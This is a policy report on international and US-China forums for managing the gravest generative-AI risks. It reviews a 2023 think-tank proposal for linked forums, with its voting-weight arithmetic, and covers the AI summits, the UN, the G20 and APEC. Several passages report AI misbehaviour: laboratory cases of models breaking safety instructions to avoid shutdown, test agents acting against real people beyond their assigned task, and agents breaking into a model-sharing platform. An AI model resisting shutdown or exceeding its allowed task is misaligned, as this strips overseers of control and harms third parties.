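# International and US-China forums for the gravest risks of generative AI

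## What are the highest-consequence risks, and what kinds of forum can governments discuss them in?

Generative AI produces text, code, images or actions from patterns learned in training. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The highest-consequence risks from these models are those that could cause mass or cascading harm across borders. Four matter most for diplomacy: weapons of mass destruction made with AI help, AI systems that escape human control, large cyberattacks, and wars that begin or widen by mistake.

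Governments have no settled place to discuss the highest-consequence risks of generative AI. The UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and other experts in 2025, and the United Nations published its first findings in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel reviewed existing summits, conferences, standards bodies and industry groups and found each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

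### Four risks

Frontier models can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mainly by supplying knowledge they lack. A person in one country can question a model built in another and release a pathogen that spreads worldwide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models can already give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. They had not established that the models would do so, and the report leaves uncertain how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back. *Converging Risks* (2026), a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, treats materials,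 laboratory work and skills learned only through practice as significant barriers. It considers AI unlikely to let a non-state group build an advanced nuclear weapon in the near term, though a model could help such a group find radioactive material and plan a "dirty bomb".

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Such a system could act over the internet on computers in any country, and its developer's home country might be neither the first to notice nor the worst hit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses evidence from before December 2025, concluded that current systems had not reached that point but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. In July 2026, the United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act toward a goal with little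 supervision, will follow instructions. It cited laboratory cases in which models broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

That August, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their assigned task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector; in another, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and monitoring, and was ready to resume most of its evaluations by the start of October. Because the institute could still stop its agents, this was not loss of control in the strict sense, but the people running the test had not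 foreseen what the agents would do with an internet connection.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. These often cross borders, since attacker and victim are often in different countries and the same few operating systems and browsers run nearly everywhere. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports the institute's results from the spring, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut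 the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too.

Those results come from test ranges, and the institute cautions that they do not show how models would perform against defended company systems. Defenders also gain from advanced models. According to the United Nations panel, Mozilla's use of them raised the number of security fixes in its Firefox browser to 423 in April 2026, from a usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* did not settle whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stated its view in the title of a December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

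Military error differs from the other risks because governments themselves would commit it, and it would involve at least two of them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a satellite warning of a missile attack as false. The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI makes that sort of judgment harder. AI speeds up warning and analysis, which leaves less time to check. Its outputs are hard to trace to a cause, so officers may mistake a malfunction for an enemy's move, and people under pressure tend to defer to a machine that looks authoritative. The rival then uses its own AI systems to interpret their reaction. These problems bear on strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on history and reasoning than on data, since the Federation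 finds few cases, if any, of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear or near-nuclear setting.

Experts disagree about how much weight these dangers deserve, and much of the disagreement is about what sort of technology AI is. The Federation sorts opinion into three camps. The first sees AI as a mirage, with hype that distracts officials from fraud and premature deployment. The second sees it as a powerful but "normal" technology, like electricity, that does harm mainly through misuse and fallible institutions. The third expects increasingly autonomous systems that could become a threat in their own right, and ranks loss of control as the first concern. The camps differ mainly over how far and how fast AI will gain autonomy, which nobody can settle in advance.

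Lists of the gravest risks differ for the same reason. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly at institutions in Beijing, ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as today's top concerns. It says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "remain insufficiently understood", and it excludes military AI from its scope. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and mass persuasion, but does not list military error separately.

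### Why one state cannot manage them alone

A government can regulate companies on its own territory, but it has much less control over a model trained and released abroad. Many developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a state that restricts a dangerous capability at home has about half a year before open models elsewhere match it.

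Restraint can also put a country at a disadvantage when its rivals do not share it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that leaders may loosen safety rules to keep up if they believe a competitor could gain a permanent lead, and the United Nations panel sees joint standards as a way to avoid that race to the bottom. Bengio made the same point in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026): "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa".

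To find out what happened, a country hit by an AI-enabled attack may need facts that only the developer or the developer's government holds. Yet the World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

The United States and China matter most because they build nearly all of these systems. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Both countries also have nuclear weapons. Chinese open models lag only a short time behind US models, which suggests that the US lead is too small for Washington to handle the problem alone.

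An agreement between the United States and China would still leave gaps. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, so it belongs in any serious discussion of military error. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC each dominate a step in making advanced chips. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so companies hold much of the information governments need.

### Kinds of forum

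Forums differ in who attends, in how many states take part, and in how firmly the result binds them.

Who attends a meeting determines what it can deliver. In a leaders-level forum, heads of state or government meet and can commit their governments. In the G7, for example, the leaders of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) meet every year, with the European Union taking part. In a working-level forum, officials, regulators and experts settle technical and practical matters, often to prepare for their leaders' meetings.

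Diplomats also sort talks by "track". Track 1 talks are between officials only. Track 1.5 talks include officials and private participants, such as scholars, retired generals or company staff, and track 2 talks have only private participants. At the Pugwash conferences, a classic example of track 2, scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Because track 2 talks bind nobody, participants can speak freely, but their conclusions have no effect unless a government adopts them. Companies fit awkwardly into this scheme. They join governments at the AI summits held since 2023 and have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

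Forums range in size from bilateral talks to small groups to worldwide bodies. The G20 is in between, with 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union as members. It includes both the United States and China, while the G7 includes only the United States. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a worldwide forum. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* as background. A larger group can better claim to represent the people who would be harmed, but it usually agrees more slowly and on less.

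The results of a meeting can be more or less binding. An exchange of views informs each side without committing it to anything. Soft law creates expectations but has no legal force. It includes codes of conduct, technical standards, voluntary commitments by developers and guidelines that governments endorse. A treaty legally binds the states that join it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with some 180 member states, works at both of the stronger levels. Its nuclear safety standards are largely soft law, while its inspections rest on binding agreements, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its members without nuclear weapons. People often propose the agency as a model for AI, but AI is harder to check than nuclear material, which inspectors can count and measure. According to the United Nations panel, even verifying that an AI system works as intended is an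 open problem. The Federation of American Scientists notes that outsiders can hardly check a state's claim to keep humans in charge of its military AI. Without such checks, a treaty may be little more reliable than a promise. Soft law is quicker to agree on. Informal coordination also has value, as Bengio argued before the February 2026 AI summit in India, where he expected no treaties.

The best kind of forum depends on the risk. A forum suits a risk if it has the right members, information and authority. The members should be those whose conduct could cause or stop the harm. They must be willing to share the facts that the work requires, whether companies, laboratories or intelligence services hold them. The people who attend must be able to get their own governments to act.

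A forum that suits one risk may not suit another. The G7 can coordinate cyber defence among its members, but it cannot bind the Chinese developers of open-weight models. Preventing an accidental nuclear exchange depends on the leaders and military commanders of the nuclear powers, so a meeting of 190 states would add little. For biological weapons, there is a case for wide membership because an outbreak could begin anywhere, but sharing the details of what a model can teach an attacker is itself dangerous. The GCSP article therefore predicts that some tests of frontier models will stay classified, while scientists standardize others for open international use.

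## What did the 2023 proposal for three linked forums say?

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed the three linked forums in its September 2023 report *Generative AI*. The report is built around six memos to senior US officials, covering innovation, governance, the economy, foreign policy, defence and intelligence. According to SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Fall Report* (2023), the memos came out one at a time in the week before the full report.

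SCSP's foreign policy memo, *Establishing U.S. Global Leadership in the Era of GenAI*, proposes three forums: a leaders-level forum on the highest-consequence risks, a leaders-level item on generative AI in US-China dialogues, and a working-level forum for like-minded nations. The governance memo adds a fourth forum, for regulators, under the G20. SCSP preferred several overlapping efforts to one because the issues are complex and leaders and regulators see them from different positions.

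SCSP wrote the proposal for a US government in competition with China. The foreign policy memo first recommends that the United States and its allies build the networks, computing and software on which other countries will run AI, and then proposes the forums. SCSP saw no contradiction between the two, arguing that a worldwide "governance floor" against misuse would leave more room for innovation above it. A Chinese official might well read the memo differently, since Beijing would be helping to manage the dangers of a contest that Washington plans to win.

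### A leaders' forum on the gravest risks

SCSP wanted the Secretary of State, at the president's direction, to create a Global AI Security Forum (GAISF) to define the highest-consequence risks of generative AI and set up safeguards against them. SCSP named two groups of risk. The first was "emergent misalignment", in which an AI system diverges from human intentions or control, and SCSP gave the example of an early-warning system that mistakes odd patterns in its data for a threat. The second covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

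This remit covers three of the four risks that matter most for diplomacy, including accidental war, which a false warning could start. SCSP did not list the fourth, large cyberattacks. Leaving them out was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, when the evidence for cyberattacks is stronger than for any of the other risks.

SCSP saw rivalry between states as the main danger. Governments, and groups tied to them, may release AI tools without safeguards to gain an edge. SCSP added in an endnote that market pressure can have the same effect, so an international agreement would need matching rules for competing companies. Allies could keep discussing AI in NATO, the G7 and AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of these includes China or Russia, and SCSP doubted that governance could work without a wider group.

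GAISF would bring together the leaders of nations and regional organisations that can shape or use generative AI "at a scope and scale that can cause or prevent a global cascading disaster". SCSP suggested 13 possible first members. Ten are countries: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Brazil. The other three are regional organisations: the European Union, the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council (a group of six Arab monarchies).

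The list follows the rule only loosely. It is hard to see how the African Union could have caused or prevented such a disaster in 2023, and it was probably included more for legitimacy than for capability. Russia belongs there chiefly because of its nuclear weapons, but by that standard Pakistan and North Korea belong there too. France would take part only through the European Union, which does not command French nuclear forces. Including the three regional organisations also weakens the case for meeting at leaders' level, because their heads cannot commit their member states' armed forces.

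SCSP did not assume that the members would trust one another. It noted that China worried about the United States at least as much as about any existential risk from AI, and that the United States had accused China in 2018 of breaking a bilateral agreement on hacking. Companies would attend by invitation. They would join the discussions that concerned them and could sit on advisory committees or working groups, but SCSP gave them no part in the leaders' decisions.

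SCSP proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on AI Security (IPAIS) to study the loss of human control over AI systems. It would bring in experts from universities, civil society and companies, and was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published two months earlier, had noted several recent proposals for an expert body of this kind. Critics feared that governments would hold back AI in general until such a panel reached its conclusions. SCSP responded to this concern by limiting the panel to loss of control.

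A month later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a panel with the same acronym but a different relationship to governments. Its seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. This panel would begin only by finding facts and would avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy. The SCSP panel, by contrast, would have worked for a forum of heads of government. Its findings would have reached leaders directly, but those leaders would have had a motive to contest any that pointed to limits on their own programmes.

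GAISF would work on weapons with bodies that already have a mandate, such as the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the worldwide ban on chemical arms. SCSP named no such body for biological weapons, and observed that the Biological Weapons Convention is monitored and enforced by coordinated national efforts rather than an international inspectorate. GAISF would therefore have had the least help from existing institutions with pathogens, although knowledge from AI models may matter a great deal in that area.

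SCSP also called the IAEA a useful but imperfect model for a future AI institution. That comparison has since met considerable resistance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to it, including that AI develops faster than institutions respond and that non-state actors play a prominent role. Several scholars would rather combine functions from multiple existing bodies than copy one.

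In the most ambitious outcome SCSP described for GAISF, leaders would direct their governments to work toward an agreed set of safeguards, perhaps with mechanisms to monitor, verify and enforce them. At a minimum, the forum would inform leaders of risks they had not foreseen or expose malign activity by irresponsible actors.

Even the ambitious result would only start a negotiation, and it would depend on methods that nobody had in 2023. SCSP conceded in an endnote that governments would first have to establish which capabilities lead to harm and whether anyone can monitor them effectively. The minimum result requires little more than a meeting, but its two parts could interfere with each other, because governments share warnings less freely when others in the room may accuse them. Some of the accused would probably be present, since China, Russia and the United States would all attend.

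### The US-China item and the like-minded forum

SCSP wanted the United States to make generative AI a priority in the channels it was then rebuilding with China, rather than create a new institution. The aim was to preserve strategic stability. The two countries led in frontier language models, so both had an interest in understanding how the technology could affect the balance between them. Talks could clarify intentions and prevent surprises, making accidental escalation less likely. SCSP pointed to the Cold War, when US talks with the Soviet Union helped keep the peace and even led to some collaboration.

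The proposal also called for a track 1.5 element that would include US and Chinese companies in the discussion. Companies often have the most advanced capabilities, so officials need their knowledge. Companies also need to know what the two governments have agreed, or they might accidentally set off an incident. SCSP compared the limits this could place on companies to the US rules that stop private firms from "hacking back" at their attackers.

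The forum for like-minded nations would have had a more competitive purpose. SCSP wanted the G7 and its partners to develop generative AI together, bring their rules closer and spread the results abroad. They would build on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had begun that May. SCSP called the wider programme "DemTech", meaning technology that democracies build in line with their values. Its reasons were partly commercial, since matching rules would let companies offer the same models across allied markets. They were also political, because SCSP expected a contest between open societies and closed authoritarian systems in which countries would choose between rival technology platforms. The forum was also meant to deal with practical dangers, such as the use of AI in elections and critical infrastructure.

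### A forum for regulators

SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, an appendix to the governance memo, describes the regulators' body in more detail than the foreign policy memo gives to any of its three forums. FAIRR would have three aims:

- preventing criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing generative AI;
- reducing its most serious harms to society, such as discrimination by biased systems;
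- managing uses that infringe on other states' sovereignty, such as foreign influence operations and cyber surveillance.

SCSP expected broad agreement on misuse, because fraud and bioterrorism hurt every state, and at least partial agreement on discrimination. Agreement on sovereignty looks much harder, because members would have to decide what counts as legitimate AI-assisted speech while some governments fear foreign disinformation and others censor across borders. SCSP put all three aims in one body because states often use non-state groups as proxies, especially online. Both FAIRR and GAISF would have discussed AI-assisted bioterrorism, one among regulators and the other among leaders.

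FAIRR would produce soft law, in the form of compatible standards and rules that each country's regulators could implement on their own. It would not be a treaty organisation, because SCSP thought that the difficulty of ratifying treaties and scepticism about international institutions ruled that out.

The G20 would supply the founding members, including China, and some legitimacy. It would also represent enough of the world economy to give outsiders reason to follow the rules. SCSP hoped China would cooperate on consistent worldwide rules, but thought that even if the forum deadlocked, Chinese membership would discourage forum shopping, the practice of taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer one wants.

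SCSP urged the US government to work with Britain to make FAIRR a central result of the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host. The G20's own leaders promised much less at their New Delhi summit in September 2023. According to the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), they pledged to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI".

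SCSP took its model from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G20 established the FSB in 2009, building on a smaller G7 forum, to coordinate the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) creates no legal rights or obligations, but members commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing regular peer reviews. The FSB's members include Chinese, Russian and American authorities, so there is a precedent for rivals working together in a technical body.

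In a peer review, members examine one country's rules and recommend changes. Examples in the FSB's *Peer Reviews* include advice to Türkiye on regulating crypto-assets and to the Netherlands on protecting its financial sector from cyberattacks. SCSP wanted national AI regulators to review each other in the same way. A country that ignored the common rules would gain a reputation for higher risk, and businesses might leave or investors might hold back. SCSP cited Pakistan, where investment was at stake after the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, put the country on its "grey list".

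Peer pressure has limits even in finance. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, has warned that countries have not achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation" of the reforms they agreed to, as FindKnowDo's *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms* reports. Peer pressure would probably work less well for AI. Investors avoid a badly supervised bank because they could lose their own money, whereas the harm from a misused AI model falls mostly on other people. Some investors might prefer a country with looser rules.

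The FSB also works on AI within its own field. In August 2026 Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks of frontier models, especially cyber risk. Compliance Alliance's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) reports that he asked authorities to support the safe release of such models. Financial regulators can press banks to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, but FAIRR was meant to include AI developers as well.

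### Who would vote, and with what weight

FAIRR would differ most from its model, the FSB, in how it made decisions. SCSP wanted FAIRR to decide by vote, with companies holding some of the votes. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* describes a plenary that decides by consensus, with 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions and others from international bodies. Larger economies and financial markets get more seats, but the consensus rule means these give them no extra votes. The FSB charter allows private companies to attend particular sessions if the chair invites them.

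SCSP reasoned that private companies drive generative AI, so rules made without them would be poorly informed. Companies that used more than a set number of operations to train a model would therefore become full voting members, though SCSP did not specify the number. Any state where such a company was headquartered would also join, even if it was outside the G20. SCSP gave the example of the United Arab Emirates, which had unveiled a large language model, Falcon 40B, in May 2023. Advisory committees of academics and civil society groups would balance the companies' influence.

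Governments would have resisted giving companies votes. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how states consulted companies and experts in the talks that led to the UN's Pact for the Future in 2024, but negotiated the commitments among themselves. Company leaders have kept their access since then, though it still falls far short of a formal vote. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that company leaders were at the table during that summer's meetings.

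SCSP proposed giving states, as a group, twice as many votes as companies and other non-state members combined. Each state would get a share of the states' votes proportional to the number of qualifying companies in its jurisdiction, "with a minimum of one vote per state".

An invented example shows why the minimum causes trouble. Suppose there are 20 states, and ten companies qualify with one vote each, which gives the states 20 votes to share. Six of the companies are American, three are Chinese and one is British, so the other 17 states have no qualifying companies. Without a minimum, the US government would get six-tenths of the states' votes, or 12, and those 17 states would get none.

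SCSP did not explain how to apply the minimum. If it applies to the weights before scaling, the United States would have a weight of 6, China 3, and Britain and the 17 other states 1 each, for a total of 27. Fitting these weights into 20 votes means multiplying each by 20/27, which leaves the US government with about 4.4 votes. If the minimum instead applies to the final votes, each of the 20 states must have at least one of the 20 votes, so every state gets exactly one.

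| Votes in the invented example | No minimum | Minimum as a weight | Minimum as a hard floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 12 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Chinese government | 6 | 2.2 | 1 |
| British government | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Each of the other 17 states | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Those 17 states together | 0 | 12.6 | 17 |
| Ten companies together | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Neither reading gives SCSP everything it wanted. If the minimum is a weight, most states get less than the one vote guaranteed under the rule, and Britain gains nothing from having a company. If it is a hard floor, votes are no longer linked to AI capability. FAIRR could keep the minimum and give the United States six votes by giving the states 27 votes in total, but the states would then have 2.7 times as many votes as the companies instead of twice as many.

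The choice would also decide who controls the forum. SCSP did not specify a voting rule, but suppose that a simple majority of the 30 votes is enough and that companies vote with their home governments, which they might not. If the minimum is a weight, the American and Chinese blocs together have 15.7 votes, a narrow majority. If it is a hard floor, they have only 11, and the 17 states without a qualifying company have 17 votes and can outvote everyone else. The US government would have one vote under the hard floor, and American companies would have six. The US would hardly have accepted that in a forum it had proposed in order to lead, and China would have had little reason to like it either.

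A government that lost a vote could ignore the result, since FAIRR's rules would not be binding. But peer reviewers would still apply the standard set by the vote, and investors might act on their reviews.

The problem shrinks as more companies qualify. With 30 companies in the same national proportions, the states would share 60 votes. The US government would get about 23 of them if the minimum is a weight and about 26 if it is a hard floor. But a forum focused mainly on the most capable models would set a high threshold that few companies would pass, so the rule is least reliable in the cases that matter most for the gravest risks.

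It also gives governments an awkward incentive to help more of their companies train models above the threshold, because each company counts once toward its government's votes, whatever its size.

SCSP wanted states to pay most of FAIRR's costs, because a forum that relied on company money would look captured by industry. Each state would pay in proportion to its voting share. In the example, the US government would pay 22% of the states' contribution if the minimum is a weight, and 5% if it is a hard floor. Companies would pay a smaller part of the budget, divided among them according to market capitalisation. SCSP did not explain how to set contributions for developers without publicly traded shares, which in 2023 included OpenAI and Anthropic.

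FAIRR could decide by consensus, as the FSB does, rather than by counting votes. Any member could then block a decision, but the United States and China would be more likely to join a body in which neither could be outvoted.

### What has come about since

Parts of the plan now exist in other forms. The United States and China revived their talks on AI in 2026 and agreed in September on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel serve some of the purposes that SCSP intended for its expert panel, and the G7 has continued the Hiroshima process. GAISF and FAIRR do not exist. The G20 only set up a task force on AI, and the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) from its September meeting affirmed that jurisdictions are entitled to regulate AI themselves. In October 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026)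 still described the international response as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding".

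## What have worldwide forums done about these risks, and what would a new leaders' forum add?

Nobody has set up GAISF, but the United States and China already meet in four sets of forums that discuss AI: the AI summits, the United Nations, the G20, and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific economies. Governments have signed many documents in these forums, but very little of the content concerns weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks or accidental war, and that share has shrunk since 2024.

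### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Vice-President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and a vice-minister of science represented China. Company chiefs and researchers also attended, but Russia did not. The governments declared that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and singled out cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of human control. They did not mention wars started by mistake. Three more summits have followed.

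| Summit | Main text | United States | China | Highest-consequence risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Names three of the four |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Took part, did not sign | Promises thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, about 60 signatories | Refused | Signed | Little |
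| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration, more than 80 signatories | Signed | Signed | Little |

The Seoul summit came closest to setting a rule. Ministers committed to defining, by the Paris summit, when a model's help with biological or chemical weapons, or its ability to evade human oversight, becomes a severe risk. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would judge a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

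The Paris summit produced no government thresholds. France had widened the agenda to jobs, energy and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final text for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, while Britain complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. The United States signed again in New Delhi a year later, although Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led its delegation, told the summit that Washington rejected global governance of AI. It could still sign because the declaration was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

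The series has no secretariat, and each host writes its own agenda. The Seoul thresholds disappeared because hosts don't have to finish what the previous summit began.

The summits' most durable product is the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead. About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) name experts to advise on it. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations. It gives diplomats from rival countries a common account of what models can do, which the declarations do not. But it is still subject to politics. The United States backed the first full edition and withheld its support from the second.

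### The United Nations

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership of any AI forum but one of the weakest mandates. All 193 UN member states could take part in its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The session ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a treaty or declaration for participants to sign. The General Assembly also limited the dialogue and the scientific panel to non-military AI, so neither can work on accidental war. Secretary-General António Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech, but the delegates had no mandate to negotiate any.

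Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes, alongside the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. Participants sent in more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. Tanner and colleagues point out that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments have the power to restrain AI companies, but they were the group least inclined to start there. Their priority is reasonable for many poorer countries, which have no frontier developers to regulate and want access to computing power.

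The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving" uses of AI. The EU warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

The scientific panel was supposed to provide that baseline, but the United States had opposed it from the start. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's first report covers seven domains, from security to child safety and culture, so the gravest risks are only part of it. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. That choice probably protects the panel. But the panel also argues in its report that by the time evidence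 of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it, and nobody in the UN system has the job of saying when to act sooner.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among officials and experts in late July. Several participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the rules. Others found it abstract and expected little from the General Assembly unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. Participants also noted that outsiders know little about how frontier laboratories handle risk beyond what the companies publish, which limits what any panel of scientists can tell governments. The panel has three years to work, but the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

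### The G20

The G20 has discussed AI for a decade. *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) examines 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and reports that the passages on AI never use the language of competition, race or rivalry. Turobov reads this as a deliberate effort to shield AI governance from great-power politics. The wording is weak evidence of such an effort, because G20 members approve their texts by consensus and any of them can strike out a hostile phrase. The documents would look much the same if the rivalry had carried on elsewhere. Turobov acknowledges that practical collaboration may be limited, but he argues that the texts give governments reference points to return to when tensions ease.

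The reference points are mostly about other matters. Successive G20 presidencies took up AI in finance, schools, farming, tourism, hiring and the fight against corruption. In September 2025 South Africa, which then held the presidency, chaired a task force meeting on AI in Cape Town. The chair's statement, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (G20, 2025), mentions a workshop on deepfakes that "some G20 members" attended. Deepfakes are the most specific danger in the statement, which covers none of the four gravest risks.

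The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. Before a ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create new bodies for governing AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety.

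The United States got most of what it wanted from the G20. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that every member, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text that asks governments to regulate sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and weigh the downsides of delaying new products. But under the principles, as quoted in MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, governments should use "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches to emerging technologies, where appropriate", and save new regulation for problems that those approaches cannot address. Loss of control is such a problem, since no bank supervisor or medicines agency is responsible for an AI system that escapes its developer. A government could therefore cite the principles in favour of new rules.

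Several people in Chapel Hill did raise the larger dangers. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, says that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, pointed to a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis spoke of the need for international standards and oversight. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, urged governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. That advice is weak for pandemics and nuclear crises, because the first actual harm could be enormous.

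China gave up little by agreeing, and neither side changed its view of global governance. At the meeting, China's delegate, the vice-minister of commerce Jiang Chenghua, called for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI standards, according to 第一财经's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

G20 leaders will consider the principles at their summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. SCSP chose the G20 as the home of its regulators' forum, FAIRR. If the leaders adopt the principles, the G20 will have stated its opposition to bodies of that kind. The Miami agenda is also narrower than in earlier years. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the US presidency cut 16 working groups to four tracks and put AI under innovation. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites diplomatic sources who said the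 summit would serve mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

### APEC in Shenzhen

China hosted APEC's leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. Donald Trump attended, having skipped the previous year's meeting in South Korea. AI had been on the agenda all year. In July, ministers in Chengdu adopted a statement on digital technology and AI, and an official forum issued another on AI development. APEC (2026) lists the forum's priorities as secure development, responsible adoption, a good environment for innovation and broad cooperation. The forum's statement also encourages members to support open-source models that have "strong security assurance". This touches on one of the harder problems, but the statement gives no test for such assurance.

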